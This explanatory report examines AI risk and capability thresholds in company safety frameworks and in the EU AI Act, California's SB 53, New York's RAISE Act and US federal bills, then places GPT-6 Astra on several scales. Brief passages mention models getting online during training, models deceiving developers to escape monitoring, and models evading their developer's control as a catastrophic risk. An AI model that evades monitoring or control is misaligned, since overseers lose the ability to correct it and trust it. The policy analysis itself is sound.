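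The models were also from mid-2025, and developers had released much more capable ones by the end of 2026, so the results can't show that Opus 5.5 or Mythos 5.2 would give novices equally little help. Anthropic similarly complains that laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A precautionary threshold favours acting on quick tests, which may be misleading, over waiting for the better evidence from trials.

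### Who checks the companies' judgements

At all three companies, insiders choose the thresholds, run or commission most of the tests and make the final decision. They also have a financial interest in the result, since crossing a threshold may delay a product or make it more expensive to run. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that information about AI's risks has come mainly from the companies, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves.

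Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a published risk report covers a model that has crossed the automated R&D threshold and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The company also shares the full report with at least 200 employees, who have a channel for reporting breaches of the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* finds the new policy more transparent than its predecessors but still largely dependent on what Anthropic reports about itself.

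The outside evaluator METR tried out this kind of review in autumn 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had access to internal data and could still disagree with Anthropic in public about a threshold, which is some evidence that the review was independent.

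Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern, but a company protecting its trade secrets would also give this reason.

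OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes its safeguards during research, internal use and public release. According to a summary by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, OpenAI trains its models in environments without internet access and automatically halts the work if its monitors detect that a model has got online. It can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

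Slower releases suggest that the requirements do constrain companies. But even when a safeguard works well, the company may still be alone in deciding when a stronger one is needed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Thresholds that companies can rewrite

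A company that writes its own thresholds can change them when a model gets close. Anthropic revised its automated R&D threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July version clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic excluded this case because it wanted the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. That reason makes sense, but the exclusion also made the threshold harder to cross.

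Anthropic nevertheless announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the stock market filing, in which the company based its decision on its overall progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, the company had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether the rule on outside review applies. That rule covers a model that has crossed the threshold, while the November decision concerned the pace of the company's research.

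That announcement counts against the suspicion that Anthropic would always redefine a threshold to avoid crossing it. It is weaker evidence that thresholds restrain the company, since the 2026 policy no longer requires an automatic pause when this threshold is crossed. Anthropic defends the changes by saying it always meant to revise the policy as it learned more. It publishes each version with a list of changes, so outsiders can at least see when a commitment gets weaker. It also argues that it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet, which would have looked stricter but achieved less. GovAI worries that the new approach may give other companies an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

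### Harms that build up slowly

Risk thresholds work best for harms that are sudden and can be traced to a particular ability. Mowshowitz criticizes OpenAI for this limitation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He points out that the company's framework includes a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its effects are either immediate or impossible to remedy.

Many social harms do not meet at least one of these conditions. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 million people slightly worse at judging whether a news story is true. No single conversation does severe damage, the effect might take years to appear, and better education might partly reverse it. The combined effect could still greatly affect an election or a public health campaign. A test of the model alone would miss much of this harm, because it depends on how many people use the chatbot and for how long.

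The companies reply that their frameworks are only one part of their safety work. OpenAI handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, investigations of misuse and limits on political campaigning. Anthropic says it wants to keep its scaling policy focused on catastrophes and covers other risks through its usage policy and research on social effects. Google DeepMind's framework does include a threshold for one social danger, manipulation, but it applies only when the expected harm is severe.

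Keeping the frameworks narrow is reasonable, since a company could hardly design one test for both biological weapons and declining trust in the news. But it leaves slow harms without a threshold at which a company must change what it is doing, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies don't set one for lost trust, dependence or unemployment.

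## Thresholds in law in the EU, the United States and China

Slow harms such as lost trust depend on how many people use a model, which a regulator can count. The EU's AI Act includes the number of users among its criteria for regulating a model more strictly. American laws and bills on advanced models do not include this criterion. They combine training compute and the developer's finances with the number of people a single incident could kill or injure. All these laws and bills mix capability, impact and proxies, sometimes within one sentence.

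### Two scales in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act classifies uses of AI on one scale and general-purpose models on another. On the scale of uses, it bans some practices, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems and requires transparency about certain others. The areas it regulates include hiring and lending, so software that ranks job applicants can bring heavy duties even if it is simple, while a far more capable system that only suggests recipes brings few or none. Legislators based the categories on the harm each use could do, but an official applying them mainly needs to know what a system is for.

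The scale for models has two levels: general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose providers have extra duties. Both scales can apply to the same software. If a recruitment firm builds its ranking tool on a model with systemic risk, the model's provider has duties because of the model, and the firm also has duties because the tool is used for recruitment.

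The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). From 2 December 2026, it also bans apps that make fake nude images of people. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still contains the original compute threshold.

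### What counts as a systemic risk

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in one long sentence, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. The sentence joins three conditions:

- The risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
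- It can spread at scale across the value chain, for example from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

The capability condition compares a model with other models, whereas DeepMind's levels compare it with people. An unchanged model can therefore stop meeting the condition as more capable models appear. The market condition concerns impact. Because it covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm, officials can act before any harm occurs.

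A popular but ordinary model is a difficult case. Suppose tens of millions of people get their news from a chatbot that is two years behind the best models and slightly favours one political party. The chatbot may well have a significant impact through its reach. But any reasonably capable model could have the same bias, so the risk is hardly specific to high-impact capabilities.

Other parts of the Act support the opposite reading. Under Recital 111, part of the explanatory introduction, a model presents systemic risks if it has either high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact due to its reach, whereas the definition requires both. Article 51 also lets the European Commission classify a model as posing systemic risk if it has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to the high-impact standard. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) follows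 this broader reading and states that some models behind the state of the art may pose systemic risks through their reach. The text therefore gives the Commission grounds to regulate the chatbot more strictly and its provider grounds to object.

### Training compute as a proxy

Testing whether a model matches the most advanced ones takes time and leaves room for dispute, so Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

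A common rule of thumb gives the training compute, *C*, of a language model with *N* parameters (adjustable numbers) trained on *D* tokens (fragments of words):

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens of text takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just over, though users would probably struggle to tell the two models apart.

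Compute is attractive to legislators because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, whereas a capability test requires an existing model. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the EU AI Act's recitals rely on this early knowledge, which developers have because they must allocate hardware in advance. Providers have two weeks to notify the AI Office after they meet the threshold or learn that they have.

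Progress in AI makes any fixed compute threshold less accurate over time. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that once took 10²⁵ operations would take an eighth of that after three years, and a model could have it while staying well below a 10²⁵ threshold. Developers with larger budgets would also keep building stronger models, so many models above the threshold would no longer be close to the most advanced.

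Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on what it is meant to identify. The EU defines high-impact capabilities relative to the best models, so its threshold should rise as those models improve. A rule about a fixed danger, such as useful help with a biological weapon, needs a threshold that falls, because the help remains just as dangerous when better models appear. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, citing better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons.

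The 10²⁵ threshold creates only a presumption, which a provider can contest by arguing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, according to Pinsent Masons. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, as summarised by Technology's Legal Edge (2025), that argument has to rest on the model's capabilities, so it isn't enough for a provider to show that it has few customers.

### Designation and the Annex XIII criteria

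The Commission can also decide to place a model at the higher level, with or without an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the opening criteria. The last column of the table below is an interpretation.

| Criterion | What the Commission considers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | Proxy for capability |
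| (b) | Quality or size of the training data | Proxy for capability |
| (c) | Training compute, or the estimated cost, time or energy of training | Proxy for capability |
| (d) | Kinds of input and output, such as text | Generality, roughly |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including of autonomy | Capability |
| (f) | Impact on the internal market due to reach | Impact |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | Proxy for impact |

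The Commission considers seven criteria, for which the annex sets no weights, and then makes a yes-or-no decision on whether the model belongs at the higher level. A provider can estimate its compute to within a few per cent but can only guess how the Commission would weigh two million users against a mediocre benchmark score.

The only number in the annex is in criterion (f), which presumes a high market impact once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Meeting this threshold satisfies only that criterion and does not decide the whole classification. The threshold is a crude measure, because 10,000 hairdressers who use a model to write appointment reminders would meet it, while a social network that offered the model to 50 million people would count as one business user. Criterion (g) could correct for this if those 50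 million people were registered.

### Reach as a criterion

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) sets out how regulators might count users properly. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, commissioned the study from outside experts, and it does not represent the Commission's position.

Reach here means the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot, but not people who read AI-written articles. If indirect exposure counted, nearly every internet user would be included for every major model, and the measure would no longer distinguish between models. The drawback is that a model used by 500 journalists has a reach of 500, even if millions of people read what they publish.

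Röttger and colleagues focus mainly on the slow harms that a widely used model could do through bias, for example by tending to argue against regulating AI. They think these risks are probably less severe than those from frontier capabilities, because reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. But they consider the risks from bias "almost certainly materialising right now", whereas experts disagree about how likely the catastrophes are. Bias also arises in ordinary use, without anyone intending harm.

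Their proposal works in four steps.

1. Providers with more than a certain number of users, probably in the thousands, report to the regulator every month. Röttger and colleagues expect this to cover hundreds of providers.
2. For each general-purpose model, a provider counts the users who sent more than *N* requests that month. *N* should be above 1, to leave out people who tried the model once.
3. The regulator adds up the figures from every provider that offers the model.
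4. If the total passes a second threshold, probably in the millions, reach becomes a relevant factor in judging systemic risk.

The third step matters because companies often use a model through an application programming interface (API), a connection between pieces of software. The developer may see only one API customer, even if that customer's app has a million users. Under the proposal, the company that runs the app reports those users. Some people would be counted twice, but Röttger and colleagues think the effect would be negligible.

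Easier sources of data are poor measures of how much people use a model. Downloads and search traffic measure popularity rather than use, and anyone can inflate the number of mentions on social media. Surveys don't work either, because the EU AI Act regulates individual models, and most people know that they use ChatGPT but not which version of which model.

Counting users by model has its own weakness, because similar models can share a flaw but be counted separately. Suppose the trigger is five million users, and a chatbot sends each of its 12 million users to one of three similar models. If each model has four million users, none reaches the trigger, even though a bias shared by all three affects all 12 million. A regulator could add up the users of closely related models, but would then need a rule for what counts as closely related.

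It is also uncertain how much the extra duties would help. Röttger and colleagues compared their proposal with the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. They found most duties general enough to cover risks from a model's reach, since a provider could include tests for bias in its risk report. Some duties would not help, however, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, which does nothing about political bias. The draft also singled out four types of risk, all of which came from frontier capabilities. A reach criterion would bring in more companies and require officials to judge social effects as well as technical safety. Röttger and colleagues leave it to policymakers to decide whether the benefits justify these added demands.

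They exclude job losses on the ground that these come from AI in general and not from one widely used model. A reach threshold could therefore address lost trust but would leave unemployment to other laws.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) contains three thresholds.

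| Term | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Proxy for capability |
| Large frontier developer | A developer of such a model whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Proxy for resources |
| Catastrophic risk | A foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident | Potential impact |

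An incident counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model does one of three things: gives "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore uses performance for weapons, autonomy for crimes, and the number of victims or the damage in dollars for both.

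Requiring a single incident excludes gradual harms, such as a slow loss of trust in the news. If an unsupervised model cheated 60 million people out of $20 each, a court would have to decide whether the $1.2 billion loss came from one incident or 60 million.

A developer that meets the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, covering matters such as intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and regularly inform the state about risks from its internal use of models. Brookings estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law.

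Under SB 53, each large developer defines for itself the capability levels at which it must act, as the leading companies already did in their safety frameworks, and must then follow its framework. A developer that breaks its framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to be covered. It can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

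Reporting duties depend mostly on realised harm. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The developer must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, even if no one is harmed, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and may need another law. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, though only the legislature can change them. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition covers them, how simple the check is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well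 on the first two criteria but is harder for outsiders to verify, since they would need the developer's records.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official statute page, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

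The original version of New York's RAISE Act applied only to models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amended version drops the cost condition, which is an improvement because computing gets cheaper. A training run that cost $120 million one year might cost $60 million a few years later, and the original version would not have covered the later model even if it were equally dangerous.

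The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) copies California's thresholds for compute, revenue and catastrophic risk. It differs mainly in enforcement. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million each. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can issue further rules.

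### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and California's figures for deaths and damage, but it sorts developers by AI spending as well as revenue. A developer is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development, and "very large" if it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

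A developer must meet both conditions. A laboratory that spent $12 billion on AI and sold nothing would therefore not even be "large", although it might have the most capable model in the country. It would still have the basic duties of any frontier developer, and the government could stop its model in an emergency.

Very large developers would need continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation. The assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. For example, a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to 10,000 deaths, or 10 expected deaths, would pass if its use in medicine were expected to save 50 lives. The developer would have a strong incentive to give the assessor generous estimates of the benefits.

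In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Both bills therefore use an impact test with the same harm threshold to decide when the government may stop a model, but they differ in who has to be convinced and when.

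| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, after a written finding | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| Role of the courts | Review an order already in force | Decide before there is an order |
| Independent evaluators | Need a government licence | Register and certify themselves |

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Lori Trahan, a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act lasts 45 days and a final order lasts 90 days, unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that, under Anthropic's draft bill, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It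 would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

There is a reasonable case for making the government go to court first, since an order could cost a developer billions of dollars and an official might use the power to punish a company the government dislikes. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft with its own treatment by the executive branch in mind. But the government would then have to assemble a full case while the model was still in use, and evidence about a new model's dangers is often weak at first. The FRONTIER Act instead guards against abuse by letting orders expire and putting the burden of proof on the Secretary.

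The word "imminent" may matter even more than the procedure. Neither bill's test, as published or reported, specifies a probability or a time period, and neither do the definitions of transformative AI. If evaluators estimate a 10% chance that a model will contribute to a deadly attack within a year, a judge could reasonably rule either way on whether the risk is imminent. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to be present, but the attack itself could be years away. This reading would let the government act much earlier, but a court might reject it because it leaves "imminent" with little meaning.

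The two bills also differ in how their standards could change. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a compromise in which Congress sets a basic definition and an agency updates it. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach, but officials could only raise its compute threshold. They would need to lower it if smaller models became able to cause the same 50 deaths. Hashim criticises Anthropic's draft for never letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe, but says it has better provisions on security and on automated AI research.

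Either bill would override much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so the state thresholds may not last. Anthropic has said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it will revise that wording.

### China's framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, appears to grade risk by application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use. The first corresponds roughly to the EU's categories of use, the second to capability and the third to reach. The EU divides these factors between two scales, whereas the Chinese framework seems to combine them in one judgement. A system with modest capabilities could therefore rank high if a whole country relied on it for something important.

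The framework is guidance, so a grade under it creates no legal duty by itself. China's planned standard for self-driving cars, by contrast, is mandatory. Regulators could later adopt the framework's criteria in binding rules.

### A popular model and an obscure one

Of the two example models in the compute calculation, the one trained with 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations has 40 million users in the EU, including 12,000 registered businesses. The one trained with 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations is also on sale there, but only 30 research teams use it.

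| Regime | Popular model, just under 10²⁵ | Obscure model, just over 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| EU scale for models | No presumption, but the Commission may designate it | Presumed to have high-impact capabilities |
| EU scale of uses | Depends on the use | Depends on the use |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
| FRONTIER Act, if passed | Not a frontier model | Not a frontier model |
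| China's framework | Ranks higher on scale of use | Ranks lower on scale of use |

In the EU, the provider of the obscure model has to notify the AI Office within two weeks. It could argue that the most advanced models are now far ahead of its own, which would be a good argument if tests supported it. The provider of the popular model has no such duty. Its 12,000 business users create a presumption of high market impact, and its 40 million users count as well, but nothing changes until the Commission decides to act. The provider can then reply that its model's risks are not specific to high-impact capabilities.

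The American thresholds are ten times higher, and both models fall well below them. Anthropic's draft applies to "frontier developers", and if that term is defined as it is in California law, neither model would by itself bring its developer under the bill. Even if the draft applied, a government that wanted to block the popular model for its political bias would not meet the draft's test, because bias is not one of the three dangers it covers.

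If both models used ten times as much compute, 9.6 × 10²⁵ and 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, both would be well over the EU's threshold, and the EU would presume that both have high-impact capabilities. California would regulate only the second model, which has 30 customers, and not the first, which has 40 million users. If both developers had revenue of $600 million, only the second model's developer would have to publish a safety framework for its model.

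The EU can correct such a result in either direction, because a provider can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. This leaves companies uncertain and gives officials considerable discretion. California includes the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in its definition of a frontier model, so a developer just above it can't rebut the classification, and officials can't designate a model below it, however many people use it.

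## Where GPT-6 Astra falls on each scale

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and within a week two of the industry's best-known executives had linked it to the arrival of AGI. Neither said which definition or test he was using. OpenAI and outside testers published a lot about the model, so it is useful for seeing how much the scales' ratings differ.

### The September 2026 claims

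At a press briefing before the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When journalists asked whether this was a formal declaration, he answered that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack's account, quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). The April amendment to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had already removed the financial consequences of declaring AGI, so he could use the phrase freely.

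Brockman was vaguer in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" with the model before Astra, Astra itself or the one after it. Because this is a prediction about people's opinions, a survey could check it more easily than a technical test could.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then wrote that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents, which is closer to realised impact than to capability.

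OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* shows that as early as October 2025 he preferred defining an automated AI researcher to looking for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone.

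Researchers who rejected the claim that Astra is an AGI did so for different reasons. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thinks no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra by, so she doesn't think it is one. Her argument seems to be a better reason to withhold judgement than to say no.

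Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* also reports disagreement in the other direction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, which were general even though they were barely articulate. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less text and computing power to learn. Ben Goertzel, who uses Astra, finds that it only does faster what he could do himself. That doesn't disqualify Astra under the definition he and Shane Legg popularised, which requires only the cognitive tasks people typically do. His other complaint, that Astra lacks a creative spark, might count against it under that definition.

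### The AGI Society's comparison

Since neither executive had specified a test, the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (10 September 2026) compares Astra's results with tests and frameworks that researchers have proposed over the decades, from Turing's imitation game to DeepMind's levels. These include ten tasks chosen by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who would treat success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

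The society found no generally accepted empirical test for AGI, and nobody had run some of the proposed tests on Astra. For the imitation game, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. It did have the following results.

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9% |
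| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for agents | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Software work | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% |

These are benchmark scores, not human percentiles. A score of 41.4% on AutomationBench might be above or below a typical professional's, so converting it into one of DeepMind's levels would require testing people on the same tasks.

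Astra scored lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 61.2 for Astra and 65.7 for Fable 5.1. Any argument that Astra is an AGI because of its overall benchmark performance therefore applies at least as strongly to Fable 5.1.

Fortune found that OpenAI changed five metrics in the announcement after publishing it, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score, for example, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Variation of that size matters little in a broad comparison, but it could decide whether a model passes or fails when its score is close to a fixed threshold.

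### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, and a player who finishes a game but takes more actions than the baseline scores lower. To set the baseline, the ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

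Astra's two scores come from two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls its inputs, memory and access to tools. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The second harness, the provider adapter, kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each reasoning setting.

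| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best score in the standard harness by 34 points. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why memory matters so much. The standard harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

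On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Many news reports instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which, as TNW points out, is not a like-for-like comparison.

Which score should count towards a level depends on the purpose of the scale. Morris and colleagues want tests to approximate deployed performance, which is a reason to use the adapter score, since any developer who pays for the model can use the features the adapter relies on. The adapter also arguably makes the comparison with people fairer, because human players remember what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare all companies' models under the same conditions, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with that harness. If a contract required "90% on ARC-AGI-3" without naming a harness, one party could claim that Astra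 had passed and the other that it had failed by a wide margin.

Other harnesses give models even more help. One let Astra run code, and Astra wrote a maze solver for a game with moving guards. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% without Nvidia's harness and cleared every level with it, according to TNW. If clearing ARC-AGI-3 were enough for AGI, Opus 5 would be an AGI only when run in that harness.

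ARC Prize, which built the test, calls Astra a major step forward but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of the real world lacks. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize didn't select its human players for skill, so this result is weak evidence about whether Astra meets DeepMind's standard of the median *skilled* adult.

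### A model, a system or a laboratory

Within days of the launch, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations that describe fluid flow. According to the AGI Society, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The result is therefore stronger evidence of OpenAI's capabilities than of Astra's.

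If levels are assigned to models, Astra gets credit for checking the proof and the internal model for finding it. If they are assigned to systems, the two models and the checking software could together reach a level that Astra doesn't reach alone. If they are assigned to laboratories, OpenAI was already at a higher level in September than any product its customers could use.

A hospital choosing software needs to know the level of the product it will buy, including the harness. A regulator worried about secret progress in AI research needs to know about the best system inside the laboratory. DeepMind's principle is to judge a system's potential rather than its deployment, so the internal model can have its own level. Pooling the abilities of all a laboratory's systems is riskier, for the same reason as pooling specialist systems on the OECD's nine scales.

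The placements below are for the September model, GPT-6 Astra. The day before its launch, Altman told Axios (2026) that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon. By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had both overtaken GPT-6 Astra on the research group Epoch AI's benchmark index.

### Seven placements

Placements marked "Inference" in the last column come from applying the scale's wording to public evidence, not from OpenAI or the scale's creators.

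| Scale | Placement | Main evidence | Who made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's matrix | General, at least Emerging; Competent is plausible but unproven | Strong results in several fields, but no human percentiles on an agreed list of tasks | Inference |
| AGI Score | No published score on the definition's website | The site lists GPT-4 and GPT-5 | No placement |
| OpenAI's stages | Fits the descriptions of Levels 1 to 4 | Solves hard problems, operates computers, helped with new mathematics | Inference |
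| Levels of transformative AI | Arguably narrowly transformative | Could permanently change computer security | Inference, and partly a forecast |
| DeepMind's autonomy levels | From 2 to 4 or 5, depending on the product | The same model runs in chat, coding and always-on agents | Inference |
| OpenAI's risk categories | Critical for cybersecurity | Expert assessments and tests of the model without its usual safeguards | OpenAI |
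| EU AI Act | General-purpose model with systemic risk, by presumption | More than 100,000 chips used in training | Inference |

On **DeepMind's matrix**, Astra could well be a Competent AGI if the rule required only a majority of tasks, but it might not qualify if a test of metacognition were compulsory. TNW reported that its hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor. That is still a poor result for a system that ought to recognise what it doesn't know.

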